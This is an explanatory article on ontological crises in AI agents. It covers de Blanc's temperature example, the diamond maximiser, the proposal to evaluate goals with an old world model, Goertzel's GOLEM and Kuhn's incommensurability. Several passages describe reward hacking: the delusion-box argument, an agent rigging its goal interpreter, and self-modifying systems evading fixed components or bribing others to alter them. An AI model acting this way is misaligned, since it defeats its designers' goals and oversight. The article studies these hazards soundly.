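# AI agents that keep their old world model to evaluate their goals

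## What is an ontological crisis, and what would it mean to keep the old model?

An ontological crisis occurs when an agent's goal refers to things that its best model of the world no longer contains. People can have one too, but the term comes from artificial intelligence (AI), where an agent is any system that acts to achieve a goal, usually one that somebody had to write down. Peter de Blanc, then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a research nonprofit, described the problem in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). The agent starts with one model of the world, and the programmer writes the goal in that model's terms. The agent then learns a better model that has different terms.

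Most proposals are attempts to rewrite the goal. A less explored idea is to leave the goal unchanged and have the agent predict with its new world model while still using the old one to judge what is good.

### World models and utility functions

A *world model* is an agent's representation of what states the world can be in, how actions change them and what the agent would then observe. De Blanc uses a simple kind with a finite number n of hidden states. At each time step the agent acts, and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the action and the previous state. The new state determines the probabilities of what the agent senses. The whole model consists of an n-by-n table of probabilities for each action and a single table that links states to observations.

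A model's *ontology* is the kinds of things and states it recognises. A chess program's ontology, for example, includes pieces and squares but not wood or plastic. Philosophers use the word for the study of being, but computer scientists use it for the way a particular system represents reality, as Pärnpuu (2016) explains in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, a philosophy thesis from the University of Tartu.

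A *utility function* gives each state a number, higher for states the agent prefers, and the agent picks the actions it expects to score best. The function causes trouble because it covers only the states of one model.

Could a designer avoid the trouble by fixing the ontology for good, or by building an agent with no world model at all? De Blanc deals with the fixed ontology in a sentence: such an agent is not very powerful. As for doing without a model, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, give a mathematical reason to doubt that it can be done. They define a world model narrowly, as an estimate of the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with a limit on the error. Then they prove that a capable agent's choices reveal such an estimate. The method is to offer the agent either-or goals and note which branch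 it goes for. If the agent can handle sequences of up to n sub-goals (n now counts sub-goals), and succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent, the error is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a transition with even odds, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, the estimate is within about 0.075 of the true probability, and longer sequences tighten this bound. The proof assumes a finite, fully observed environment whose rules stay the same, and the result does not hold for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. It suggests that a designer who builds an agent to be competent over long horizons will also get a learned world model, even if no component of the code is labeled as one.

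### The temperature example

De Blanc's example is an agent taught classical physics, with the goal of keeping a region of space at a particular temperature. The programmer wrote the goal in terms of the agent's *old model*, in which the world consists of atoms and temperature depends on how they move, so the goal is easy to write.

Suppose a quantum ontology now replaces the classical one. The agent's utility depended on temperature, which depended on the movement of atoms. But atoms are not clearly defined objects in a quantum ontology, and the new model may not represent them at all. Although the agent might predict thermometer readings better than before, it can no longer tell which of the predicted states are good.

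Let O₀ be the set of states in the old model and O₁ the set in the new one. The programmer supplied a function U from O₀ to the real numbers. The agent now needs a number for each state in O₁, but U is defined only on O₀. U therefore doesn't imply that the agent will behave badly, or in any other particular way, under the new model.

Physicists were able to carry temperature over into quantum theory without any crisis because they had a good sense of what they had used the concept for and could check a new definition against that. An agent whose goal is just a function on atomic states has no such knowledge to check against unless somebody builds it in.

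A change much smaller than new physics can cause an ontological crisis. *Ontology identification*, an article on the website Arbital that Pärnpuu credits to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, discusses an agent whose goal is to make as much diamond as possible, where diamond means carbon atoms each bound to four other carbon atoms. Suppose the agent's model stores carbon atoms as objects of type 6, and the programmer writes a utility function that counts type-6 objects bound to four others of the same type. If the agent then finds a more efficient way to represent molecules in its model, the function counts nothing. According to the article, this sort of problem should arise long before any agent revises physics. Pärnpuu, writing in 2016, thought the problem was not yet practical because programmers could always fix the representation by hand. That remedy becomes less reliable as agents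 do more of their learning unsupervised.

The standard human comparison is the loss of religious faith. *Ontological Crisis*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of this discussion took place, also uses it. A believer who helps the poor because the Bible says so may stop believing and still help the poor out of common decency. Pärnpuu points out that people tend to come through this because most of what they do rests on several motives, so if they lose one, the others remain. An agent with a single written utility function has no other motives to fall back on.

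### Defining the goal over percepts

One way to avoid an ontological crisis is to define the agent's goal in terms of its percepts, the raw inputs it receives, rather than the world. Percepts stay the same kind of thing whatever the agent comes to believe about their causes. For example, AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of a universal agent, tries to maximise the numbers that arrive on a reward channel, and no discovery about atoms can make those numbers meaningless.

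De Blanc rejects this approach, though he grants that it avoids the crisis. The people who build an agent want it to make certain changes in the environment. A reward signal is only a proxy for those changes, and the agent may find it easier to manipulate the system that produces the signal than to make the changes.

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, reports an argument by Ring and Orseau that makes this worry concrete. They imagine a "delusion box", a device that lets the agent alter its observations before it receives them. With the box, the agent can show itself the maximum reward of 1 at every step, whereas without it the agent earns some lower average r. If the agent assigns probability p to the box existing and working, using the box is worth at least p. Not using it is worth at most rp + (1 − p), generously assuming that the agent would get full reward in a world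 with no box. If r = 0.6 and p = 0.9, using the box is worth at least 0.9 and not using it at most 0.64. At this r, using the box is the better choice once p exceeds about 0.71, and the agent can raise p by exploring. Hibbard notes that the argument is not a complete proof, but it is hard to see what would stop an agent that values only its percepts.

Hibbard's remedy is to compute utility from a learned model of the environment. For example, he can't see or hear his dogs, so he concludes that they are resting in the kitchen and are reasonably happy. He cares about the dogs' state, and he infers it from his model when he can't observe it. Such an agent would first infer the most probable model from its history of actions and observations, then average utility over the hidden states that the model makes likely. Hibbard shows with two simple examples that this agent avoids deluding itself,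 but he offers no general proof.

The remedy brings back the original difficulty. The agent has not yet learned its model, so the programmer can only supply specifications, such as a description or some photographs of a person, and hope that they match some structure in the model the agent eventually learns. Hibbard says that they may match nothing, and that the agent then fails or keeps looking.

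### Rewriting the goal in the new model

Most people would probably say at first that the agent should work out what its old terms really referred to. The diamond maker learns nuclear physics, concludes that a carbon atom was a nucleus with six protons all along, and carries on making diamonds. *Ontology identification* calls this "utility rebinding" and describes it as an open problem that lacks even a candidate formula for the common-sense behaviour. De Blanc had already proposed a procedure that searches for the mapping between the two models that comes closest to a perfect match and uses it to translate the utility function, but he called it ad hoc.

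Rewriting the goal also involves value judgements that no person made. Once the agent knows about neutrons, it can distinguish carbon-12 from carbon-14, which has two more of them. The programmer, who wrote the goal in terms of plain atoms, never considered whether a diamond made of carbon-14 should count, but any procedure that rewrites the goal will settle the question. The result hardly matters for diamonds, but it could matter a great deal for a term like "person".

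### Keeping the old model as the frame for judgement

The third response comes from a reader's comment on a 2016 LessWrong post by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong. The commenter wondered whether one could permanently anchor an agent to its original ontology. The agent could build any models it needed, but it could assign value only in terms of the concepts it started with.

In one case the commenter describes, an agent raised inside a simulation learns that it is in one but still evaluates its decisions as if value resided at the level of the simulated world. In another, an agent raised in a restricted environment learns about the world beyond it but still judges its decisions by their effect on the simple concepts it began with. In a third, an agent raised in the ordinary world learns that its physics was wrong but still values the things it valued under the old physics. The commenter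 wanted agents to be able to understand everything and still care about humans after discovering that humans are cellular machinery. The commenter also suggested a looser variant, in which the agent could move its values into new terms after passing a test of agreement with the old ones.

The anchoring proposal differs from a design in which the agent keeps its old model for every purpose, including prediction. *Ontology identification* also considers that design. If a diamond maker can only entertain hypotheses in which the world consists of classical atoms, it can't conclude from quantum experiments that the world is quantum. The simplest explanation still open to it is that an enormous computer made of classical atoms is simulating quantum physics and feeding the output to its camera. The agent then tries to maximise diamond in the universe outside that computer, and nobody can say what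 it would do in ours. The anchoring proposal avoids this because the agent uses the old model only to judge how good an outcome is, so it can still believe in quantum fields as firmly as the evidence warrants.

Another participant in the same discussion replied that people already seem to do this. The comparison has some merit. *Ontology identification* similarly observes that human desires evolved together with certain built-in representations, such as those of other people, and that these desires do not respond when someone pictures the same people as arrangements of atoms. A chemist comforts a crying child without first deciding which arrangements of molecules amount to distress. But human values also get confused where the everyday picture of the world fits badly, so the comparison shows at most that keeping the old model can work under familiar conditions.

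Not everyone in this literature thinks keeping old goals is the cautious choice. LessWrong's wiki entry says that an agent that keeps using its old preferences after a crisis could cause a catastrophe, but that an agent that revises its preferences could also become dangerous. The entry does not argue for either claim at length.

The proposal is only a few sentences in a comment, with no equations or algorithm, and nobody appears to have built an agent to this design. Anyone who tried would have to answer two questions that the comment leaves open.

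One problem is how to link the two models. The agent predicts in one set of terms and evaluates in another, so it needs an *interpreter* that maps each new-model state to an old-model state or to a probability distribution over old-model states. A programmer can't write the interpreter without knowing what the new model will look like. A translation also may not exist, because two models can make exactly the same predictions and have quite different internal structures, a point that *Natural Latents* (2025) connects with the philosopher W. V. Quine. In that paper Wentworth and Lorell give conditions under which one agent can guarantee that its internal variables are a function of another agent's, and the guarantee tolerates some error in meeting the conditions. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey of open problems for mathematicians, calls this a first answer to whether an alien mind could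 divide the world into concepts that ours cannot express. The result helps only partly with an ontological crisis. The theorems concern agents that agree in their predictions, but an agent normally replaces its model because the new one predicts better.

The other question is what the agent should do when there is no link to find. Some states of the new model will be *undescribed situations*, for which the old model has no fitting description. The agent raised in a restricted environment will meet many of them when it first leaves. It still has to compare plans that lead to such states with plans that do not, so it must assign those states a value.

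## How can an agent predict with a new model and evaluate with an old one?

The standard mathematics of decision-making contains only one world model. In the version in *Math for AI safety*, the agent updates its beliefs about the current state with every observation, but its model stays fixed. *Math for AI safety* acknowledges in a footnote that this is somewhat unrealistic, because real agents also revise their models. An agent that keeps its old model for evaluation has two models, so its calculation needs an extra step to connect them.

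### The calculation

Suppose the agent is considering an action a. It uses the new model to predict how likely each new-model state s₁ is to follow, which gives the probabilities P(s₁ | a). The interpreter then redescribes each of those states in old terms, where q(s₀ | s₁) is the probability that new-model state s₁ corresponds to old-model state s₀. Finally, the old utility function U supplies a number for each old-model state. The expected utility of the action is

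$$EU(a)=\sum_{s_1}P(s_1\mid a)\sum_{s_0}q(s_0\mid s_1)\,U(s_0)$$

and the agent takes the action with the highest result.

In a simple version of the temperature goal, the old model has two states, warm with utility 1 and cold with utility 0. The new model has three states, A, B and C, and the agent can choose action X or Y.

| New-model state | q(warm) | Probability after X | Probability after Y |
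|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |

Cold is worth nothing, so the value of each new-model state is its probability of corresponding to warm. Action X is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8. Action Y is worth 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7, so the agent chooses X.

The agent's choice depends on how the interpreter handles state B. If q(warm | B) = x, then X is worth 0.5 + 0.5x, which beats Y only when x is above 0.4. With x = 0.3, X would be worth 0.65 and the agent would choose Y, even though its predictions and utility function would be unchanged. An error in the interpreter can therefore do as much damage as an error in the goal.

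The 0.6 also differs in kind from the probabilities of X and Y, which express the agent's uncertainty about the future. The 0.6 remains even when the agent is certain that B will occur. It might mean that the agent is unsure which old state B really is, or that B is a borderline case, which the word "warm" fits only moderately well. Under the formula, B for certain is worth exactly as much as a gamble with a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of C, whichever meaning the designer intended. That seems harmless for temperature, but someone could reasonably treat a being that is a borderline case of a person differently from a 60% chance of a full person.

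Goals that extend over time cause another problem. Suppose the goal is to keep the region warm for ten steps in a row, and the agent expects it to stay in state B throughout. If the agent interprets each step independently, the probability of success is 0.6^10, or about 0.006. If the agent is instead unsure whether B counts as warm at all, the same answer applies to every step, so the probability is 0.6. The designer has to decide which is right, or build an interpreter that works on whole histories instead of single states.

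For a single change of model, this calculation is the same as rewriting the goal. The agent could compute the inner sum once for each new-model state and use the resulting values, 1, 0.6 and 0, as its utility function on the new model. De Blanc proposes this, and suggests that programmers could specify a family of possible models and translate the utility function into all of them before switching the agent on. An agent that keeps its old model discards nothing after the translation, so it can correct the interpreter when it learns more about state B.

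An agent needs no interpreter if every model it might adopt already contains the thing it values. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) makes this assumption. Its agent revises its beliefs about which causal model is right, but every candidate model contains the same designated utility variable and, together with the background conditions, determines its value. The agent could discover that a heater has no effect on comfort without having to ask what comfort is. The assumption is reasonable in a study of causal learning, but it rules out ontological crises.

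### Where the interpreter could come from

The programmer doesn't know the new model in advance, so the agent has to construct the interpreter itself. The internal states of the two models may have nothing obvious in common, but the models share the agent's possible actions and sensor signals, which De Blanc assumes stay the same when the model changes. He leaves the case of new sensors or motors for later work.

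The agent could compare the structures of the two models, as in de Blanc's search for the mapping that comes closest to a perfect match. This needs no human help and doesn't depend on the names of the states. However, de Blanc says the computation is intractable for large models. The search also ignores the utility function, so confusing warm with cold is penalized no more than confusing two states that nobody cares about.

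A second approach is to run the old model on the observations that the new model predicts. Hibbard gives a formula that one can adapt for this. In his design the agent learns a model m and values a history h of actions and observations by

$$u(h)=\sum_{z}P(z\mid h,m)\,u_m(h,z)$$

where z is a possible history of the model's hidden states. Hibbard's agent uses its learned model for everything. To turn the formula into an interpreter, put the old model in place of m and take the observations in h from the new model's predictions. Suppose that state B produces a high thermometer reading 60% of the time, and that in the old model a high reading proves the region is warm and a low one proves it is cold. Then q(warm | B) = 0.6.

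This approach is convenient because the old model already includes a table linking its states to observations. But it is least reliable when the old model can't explain the observations well, which is normally why an agent changes its model. Suppose that in the old model a region never cools while its heater is on, and the agent observes a heated region cooling. The old model gives this history a probability of zero, so Bayes' rule, which divides by that probability, is undefined. If the probability is tiny instead of zero, Bayes' rule gives a result, but the result depends on whichever unlikely explanation in the old model happens to fit the data. The approach also depends on what the sensors register, so some plans could mislead the old model.

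The agent could instead learn from records of past situations, each containing the raw observations and an old-model label. Once it has the new model, it works out which new-model state each record belongs to and counts the labels for each state. If ten records belong to state B and six of them are labelled "warm", the estimate of q(warm | B) is 0.6. A participant in the 2016 discussion of anchoring expected an agent with such data to get through an ontological crisis naturally, but thought its behaviour in unfamiliar environments was a separate problem that perhaps only more data could fix.

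With only ten records, the standard error of that estimate is about 0.15, so the true figure could plausibly be below 0.4, where Y becomes the better action. A hundred records with the same proportion would reduce the standard error to about 0.05, and X would be a fairly safe choice. If a state has never occurred, there are no records to count.

The agent could ask its programmers to label more cases, but the Arbital article that introduced the diamond maker describes a complication. The agent has to know who its programmers are, and its definition of a programmer may use the same outdated terms as its goal. If that definition mentions carbon atoms and the agent now finds only quantum fields, it can no longer identify its programmers or the diamonds.

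Labelled cases still look like the best starting point, provided that people supplied the labels, because none of the other sources adds new information about what people meant. If the old model produced the labels, the agent is just running that model on past observations instead of predicted ones. Whichever source the designer picks, the agent has to keep the interpreter up to date. Hibbard expects agents in the physical world to go on learning, and he notes that the link between a goal's specifications and the parts of the model may change as they do.

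### Letting the agent switch after a test

In the looser variant from the 2016 comment, the agent may redefine its values in the new ontology only after it finds a mapping good enough that the old and new versions give the same answers on questions of value. If it never finds one, it keeps using the old version.

The comment doesn't specify which questions the agent should use, or how close the answers have to be. The agent could, for example, propose a utility function V on new-model states and compare it with the value that the interpreter and U give each state. It would switch to V if the two values were close enough for every state on a test list. In the warm and cold example, V would have to give A, B and C values close to 1, 0.6 and 0.

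Comparing only the agent's choices would be a weaker test. Suppose V gives B a value of 0.9, and therefore gives X 0.95 and Y 0.7. V ranks X above Y, as the old goal does. Now add an action Z that leads to B for certain. The old goal ranks Y above Z, by 0.7 to 0.6, but V ranks Z above Y, by 0.9 to 0.7. A test that offered only X and Y would miss this difference.

Checking for agreement on a good list of old cases would catch a crude failure, such as a diamond counter that returns zero because the agent has changed how it stores molecules. If the old cases are a random sample of those the agent will go on to face, 1,000 cases without a disagreement would also give 95% confidence that the rate of disagreement is below about 0.3%. But when an agent has just learned new physics or left a restricted environment, its old cases are not a random sample of the ones it will face. The agent will also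 search for outcomes that V rates highly, and V will rate some of them too highly.

The test can miss the difference between two new definitions of a carbon atom, one requiring a nucleus with six protons and the other requiring six protons and six neutrons. Both agree with the old goal on every diamond made purely of carbon-12. They disagree about a diamond made of carbon-14, which the old model would classify as a diamond because the atoms form the same bonds. If someone puts such a diamond on the list, the second definition fails. Even then, the agent learns only which definition agrees with the old goal, not whether the programmer would have wanted carbon-14 to count.

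The test also depends on the interpreter's accuracy. If the interpreter gives B a value of 0.6 when the correct value is 0.2, the test will reject a V that gives B 0.2 and accept one that gives it 0.6.

A more basic difficulty with this variant is that if V agrees with the old goal on every state of the new model, switching to V saves some computation but doesn't change any choices. The switch can change choices only in states where the agent hasn't checked for agreement, such as undescribed situations, which are probably why a designer would want the switch. A cautious designer could let the agent use V but have it keep computing the old goal as well, to detect later disagreements.

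Hibbard's agent also changes its utility function partway through its life, but a different test determines when. It starts with a training function that rewards learning about the environment, and it can switch to its proper goal once its predictions are accurate enough. Predictive accuracy is much easier to measure than agreement about value, but it doesn't help determine whether a goal has survived a change of model, since an agent can go through an ontological crisis because its predictions have improved.

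### Why the old model should not do the predicting

The Arbital article describes an agent that must use its old model both to predict and to evaluate. The agent, AIXI-atomic, is a variant of Hutter's AIXI, which considers every computer program that could be generating its observations. AIXI-atomic considers only programs that simulate a universe of classical atoms and stay within some limit on length and running time. Each simulated universe contains one extraordinarily powerful computer for the agent to run on, and a fixed rule converts the simulated light reaching the agent's webcam into the data the agent should expect.

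The restriction makes sense because nobody has a general method for finding the diamonds inside an arbitrary program that predicts webcam data well, but in a simulation made of atoms, a short routine can count the carbon atoms bonded to four others.

This agent's hypotheses do not include our universe. In the article's generous scenario, the programmers patch the classical rules until they fit everything observed so far, but later experiments still reveal nuclei and quantum effects. The agent therefore comes to believe in the giant classical computer that simulates quantum physics, and pursues diamond outside it.

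One might think that the agent goes wrong only because its beliefs are false, and that it would behave sensibly if it could believe in quantum physics. The article shows why this isn't enough. Suppose that the agent can believe in quantum universes, but its utility function gives them all the same value c because none of them contains a fundamental carbon atom. Let p be the probability it gives to quantum universes, and let E(a) be the amount of diamond it expects from action a if the universe is classical. Then

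$$EU(a)=(1-p)\,E(a)+p\,c$$

As long as p is below 1 and doesn't depend on the action, the term pc is the same for every action. The factor 1 − p shrinks the differences between actions but doesn't change their order, so the agent ranks its actions by E(a). AIXI-atomic ranks them the same way because it gives quantum universes zero probability. With p = 0.999 and c = 0, an action that would make 10 diamonds in a classical universe scores 0.01, and one that would make 8 scores 0.008. The agent chooses the first action because of what it would do in a classical universe, even though the agent is 99.9% sure that it lives in a quantum one.

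Accurate predictions will not help an agent that keeps its old model if the interpreter fails. If the interpreter can't connect quantum states to old-model states, and the agent gives every quantum state the same default value, the agent will behave just like AIXI-atomic, even though its physics is correct. To avoid this, the interpreter has to give different old-model descriptions to different quantum states, so that a state with more of what people call diamond gets a higher score.

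Some interpreters might also reintroduce the giant computer as an explanation. If the old model covers every possible classical universe, running it on the predicted results of a quantum experiment will produce the same explanation that AIXI-atomic reached. Structural matching could produce it too, because a simulation of quantum physics has nearly the same structure as quantum physics. Labelled examples of actual diamonds should work better, since they tie the term "diamond" to objects in the agent's own surroundings.

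### Do people already work this way?

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about decision theory, argued in 2012 that people do something similar. Dai imagined a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house. Its goal refers to the everyday objects in its world model. When a prankster replaces that model with one based on modern particle physics, the goal no longer has valid inputs and the robot crashes.

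People who study particle physics can still function afterwards. According to Dai, this is because they keep their everyday model, whose basic items are oneself, other people and inert matter, and their preferences still apply to those items. They only add some rules of thumb for using physics when it improves a prediction. For example, an engineer may use physics to find out whether a bridge will hold, but then thinks about the result in terms of the people on the bridge, without having to decide which movements of particles amount to pain.

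People have an easier task than the agent in the formula. They predict mostly with the old model and consult the new one now and then, so they have to interpret only a few results, such as whether the bridge holds. The artificial agent predicts everything with the new model and has to interpret all of the results. Dai also doubted that the human approach would still work in a future with many copies of the same person, or with merged minds without clear boundaries between individuals.

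In the discussion that followed, one participant argued that preferences never become undefined. Some physical process already turns the state of the world into a person's everyday picture of it, and the person's preferences turn that picture into a judgement. Together, these steps form a function from the physical world to judgements, even if nobody can write it down. On this view, problems arise later, when people see in detail how their judgements work and want to improve them. Dai asked what this process was, given that it would have to accept any possible state of the world as input. The participant replied that whether we can describe the process is a separate question from whether the preferences have a meaning.

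That reply is fairly convincing for people, since their brains do carry out the conversion in the situations they meet. But the process the participant described is an interpreter, and the designer of an artificial agent has to build it and decide what it does with states that no brain has ever encountered.

Another participant pointed to infants, who developmental psychologists once held learn only gradually that objects continue to exist when out of sight. If that is right, babies' world model changes greatly, and it seems implausible that their utility function changes with it. This suggests that preferences can sometimes take inputs from more than one model. But every human brain goes through this change, so the example is weak evidence about an agent that meets unexpected physics.

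A third participant couldn't see a crisis, because people manage to apply their moral views every day. Dai replied that people do have to ask when a fetus becomes able to feel pain that matters morally, and whether animals can. The participant had an answer to each question and found neither especially difficult. Dai did not think that losing religious faith was much of a test, because a picture of the world with gods, people and matter is much closer to one with only people and matter than to one with only particles.

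Everyday concepts also probably change when science advances. In a separate discussion, a commenter pointed out that people before Darwin already had the idea that organisms are well fitted to their surroundings, but it was mixed up with their theology. The theory of evolution changed that idea as well as improving predictions. Dai's account therefore fits some human concepts better than others, and nobody in the discussion suggested a way to measure how many it fits.

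### Goertzel's fixed evaluator

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel has come closest to a design with a permanently fixed evaluator. *GOLEM* (Goertzel, 2014) presents an architecture intended to preserve an agent's goals while the agent radically improves itself. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021), a later overview of Goertzel's work, lists the architecture's components. A predictor estimates how likely a candidate program is to lead to each possible future world, and a goal evaluator calculates how well each world fulfils the goal. A third component searches for better programs, and the system runs whichever offers the best prospect of achieving the goal. The system can also replace its predictor with a better one, using a hard-wired tester that checks how well each candidate predictor would have predicted the past.

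In the fixed version of GOLEM, the goal evaluator, the tester, the master program and the format of the historical records never change. In the adaptive version, everything can change. Goertzel thinks the fixed version is easier to prove safe, but finds it odd to constrain an advanced system forever with requirements from a much less advanced one.

Fixed GOLEM separates prediction from evaluation in the same way as the agent that keeps its old model, but it has no interpreter. A new predictor, however sophisticated internally, therefore has to translate its own descriptions of future worlds into the old terms that the evaluator can use. The tester would catch a bad translation only if the mistake affected how well the predictor accounted for the recorded past.

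Goertzel had noticed a version of this problem when he first sketched the architecture in a blog post, *Chinese Parent Theorem* (2010). In that sketch, the evaluator sits outside the system, like a parent who constantly reminds a child of its goals. Goertzel conjectured, without proof, that the system would maintain its architecture if the evaluator did its job correctly and nobody interfered with the hardware. He suspected that the hard part was creating an evaluator that updates the goal correctly as new information about the world arrives, and preserves the spirit of the original when the details have to change. An agent that keeps its old model doesn't update its goal, but it faces much the same difficulty whenever it updates its interpreter.

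Goertzel has since become sceptical of fixed components. In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024), he gives several reasons why they probably won't work for systems at or above human level. The adaptable parts of such a system will often find ways around the fixed parts. Human goals are ambiguous and keep changing, so an exact copy of them may not be coherent. The system could also persuade or bribe others to alter the components it can't alter itself.

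These arguments are brief and no experiments support them, but the one about adaptable parts applies directly here. In an agent that keeps its old model, the utility function is fixed and the interpreter is adaptable. If the agent could set q(warm | s₁) to 1 for every new-model state, every action would score 1 and the fixed utility function would no longer affect the agent's choices. The designer therefore has to ensure that the agent adjusts its interpreter only to make it more accurate.

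As an alternative, Goertzel proposes "metagoals", which are goals about how the system's other goals may change. One kind uses the contraction mapping theorem. If each round of self-modification brings any two possible versions of the system closer together by at least a fixed proportion, repeated rounds lead to a single stable version. The theorem doesn't guarantee that this version has the goal the programmers wrote, so the design has to ensure that separately. The theorem also requires a way to measure the distance between versions. When their goals refer to different ontologies, measuring that distance involves much the same problem as building an interpreter.

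By 2026, Goertzel had moved further away from a separate evaluator. *Goals That Grow Back* argues that a system truly has a goal only if it can regenerate the goal from its memories and habits after someone deletes the written version. Goertzel proposes to test this by damaging copies of a system and measuring how quickly the goal recovers, but he had not yet run the experiments. When the system changes its own structure, it would have to supply a "migration map" from the old structure to the new one, as programmers do when they reorganise a database, so that the repair process can reattach the goal in the right place. Such a map could preserve the connection between a goal and the agent's decisions. That is a separate question from whether "diamond" still refers to the same objects under new physics, which the proposed damage tests would not measure.

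## What does Kuhn's contrast between translating a theory and learning its language show?

Philosophers of science asked whether an old term keeps its reference under a new theory long before anyone asked this about machines. In 1962, Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend independently borrowed the word "incommensurable" from geometry. The side and the diagonal of a square are incommensurable because no unit of length fits a whole number of times into both. Kuhn (1983), in *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability*, recalled that both of them had applied the word to theories in which terms such as "force" or "element" had changed their meaning. They claimed that nobody could define all the terms of one such theory in the vocabulary of the other.

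If they were right, an agent that tries to rewrite its goal after its theory of physics changes may be attempting something impossible. But Kuhn also argued that people can learn to use old terms correctly even when they can't translate them, which is more encouraging for an agent that keeps its old model. He was writing about historians and scientists, so only part of his argument may apply to agents.

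### Translation and language learning

Kuhn came to the idea as a graduate student in the 1940s, when much of Aristotle's physics struck him as nonsense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories*, the text began to make sense once he stopped reading "motion" as only change of position. Aristotle's word also covered growth and several other kinds of change.

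Kuhn's 1983 paper distinguishes translation from interpretation, which he thought his critics had confused. Melogno (2020) explains in *Interpretación, traducción y comunicación, variedades de la inconmensurabilidad* that a translator already knows both languages and looks for equivalent expressions. An interpreter, in Kuhn's sense, starts out knowing only one language and faces material that is at least partly unintelligible. If the attempt succeeds, the interpreter learns the second language and can use its words properly, even if some have no counterpart in the first. Interpretation in this sense is language learning, which is different from the job of an agent's interpreter, which assigns old-model states to new-model ones.

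In *Dubbing and Redubbing*, Kuhn describes translation as a nearly mechanical procedure that follows a manual, which is stricter than everyday translation. For each context, the manual lists which strings of words can replace which others without making a true sentence false. A replacement can be a long phrase, so translation doesn't require a single matching word.

The claim is also local. Most terms that two rival theories share work the same way in both, and problems of translation arise only for a small cluster of interdependent terms. Sankey (1993), in *Kuhn's Changing Concept of Incommensurability*, shows that Kuhn reached this modest position in stages. In 1962, his notion of incommensurability also covered standards of good science and what scientists perceive. Feyerabend's version remained broader, applying to all of a theory's terms, including those for observations.

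In a 1970 postscript, Kuhn advised scientists on opposite sides of a revolution to become translators. Kindi (2017), in *A Reconsideration of the Relation Between Kuhnian Incommensurability and Translation*, describes how Kuhn later decided that this process was language learning. *Kuhn on Translation* (2024) defends the earlier advice by arguing that a translator's duty is to create meaning, not transfer it. That may be good advice for scientists, but a programmer would not want an agent to create new meaning when it translates its goal.

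### The phlogiston dispute

The standard test case comes from eighteenth-century chemistry. Joseph Priestley and many other chemists held that flammable things contain an ingredient called phlogiston, which they release when they burn. On this view, metals also contain phlogiston, and a metal that loses it on heating turns into a powder, its calx. A fire in a closed space goes out because the air can absorb only a limited amount of phlogiston. Antoine Lavoisier reversed this account, arguing that a burning substance takes up oxygen from the air and that a calx is a compound of metal and oxygen.

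Priestley heated the red calx of mercury and obtained mercury and a gas in which things burned unusually well. He reasoned that the calx must have taken up phlogiston to become a metal, so the gas had to be air that had lost its phlogiston. He called it "dephlogisticated air", the gas that Lavoisier named oxygen.

The philosopher Philip Kitcher proposed in 1978 that a modern reader translate Priestley's phrase "dephlogisticated air" one use at a time. The phrase referred to oxygen when Priestley was talking about the gas in his vessels, so the reader should translate those uses as "oxygen". When he meant whatever is left after phlogiston is removed from air, it referred to nothing, because phlogiston doesn't exist.

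Sankey explains in *Translation Failure Between Theories* that this method loses the belief behind Priestley's phrase. The English word "bank" becomes *rive* or *banque* in French, depending on the context, and using two words loses nothing because the two meanings are unrelated. But Priestley applied his phrase to the gas in the vessel because he believed that it was air without phlogiston. A translator who writes "oxygen" in one sentence and "air without phlogiston" in the next removes that belief, and Priestley's reasoning no longer holds together. Kuhn had made a similar objection to Kitcher in 1983. According to Kindi, he also pointed out that words such as "principle" and "element" had several roles at once in the old chemistry, so modern words can't replace them individually without breaking the connections.

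Sankey concludes that a translator would find no equivalent for "phlogiston" in the oxygen theory, although caloric, the matter of heat, is a partial match. Lavoisier thought that caloric escapes during burning, but in his theory it comes from the oxygen gas rather than the burning body, and burning does not consist of its escape.

Suppose a follower of Priestley programs an agent to produce as many litres of dephlogisticated air as possible. The agent then learns Lavoisier's chemistry and compares a plan that yields 50 litres of oxygen with one that yields 10. If it takes "dephlogisticated air" to mean the gas in Priestley's samples, the plans are worth 50 and 10. If it uses his definition, both are worth 0 and it has no reason to prefer either. The programmer surely wanted the first reading, but the agent can't learn this from the phrase, because the two readings were equivalent in the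 old model.

An agent that keeps the phlogiston model for evaluation can still describe the gas as Priestley did and count 50 litres, but only if its interpreter identifies oxygen as the gas Priestley collected. An interpreter that relied on the definition of dephlogisticated air would find none. The designer therefore faces the choice between samples and definition again when building the interpreter, although the agent keeps the original goal and can revise the interpreter later.

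### Kinds that overlap

Kuhn's later paper *The Road Since Structure* (1990) explains more exactly why translation fails. It limits the claim to terms for kinds of things, which in English are roughly the nouns that can follow "a" or "an". Under his "no-overlap principle", two kinds may not share members unless one contains the other. Every dog is a mammal, but no dog is a cat, and no gold ring is a silver ring. If people met a dog that was also a cat or, more realistically, a duck-billed platypus, they would have to redesign part of their classification, because adding a term wouldn't be enough.

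The word "planet" shows how the principle blocks translation. Ptolemy's planets were the Sun, the Moon, Mercury, Venus, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn, all circling the Earth. Copernicus removed the Sun and the Moon from the list, added the Earth, and had the planets circle the Sun. The two lists share five bodies, but neither contains the other, so a Copernican can't adopt Ptolemy's kind as an extra category.

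Kuhn objects to a Copernican simply adding the old kind to their working vocabulary as "planet-P", because people use kind terms to form expectations. If Mars belonged to both kinds, one would expect it to circle both the Earth and the Sun. Kuhn does allow speakers to add old terms if they keep them apart from the working vocabulary. He compares these terms to "grue", a philosopher's invented colour word for things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. A speaker can understand the word but shouldn't use it to predict the colour of the next emerald.

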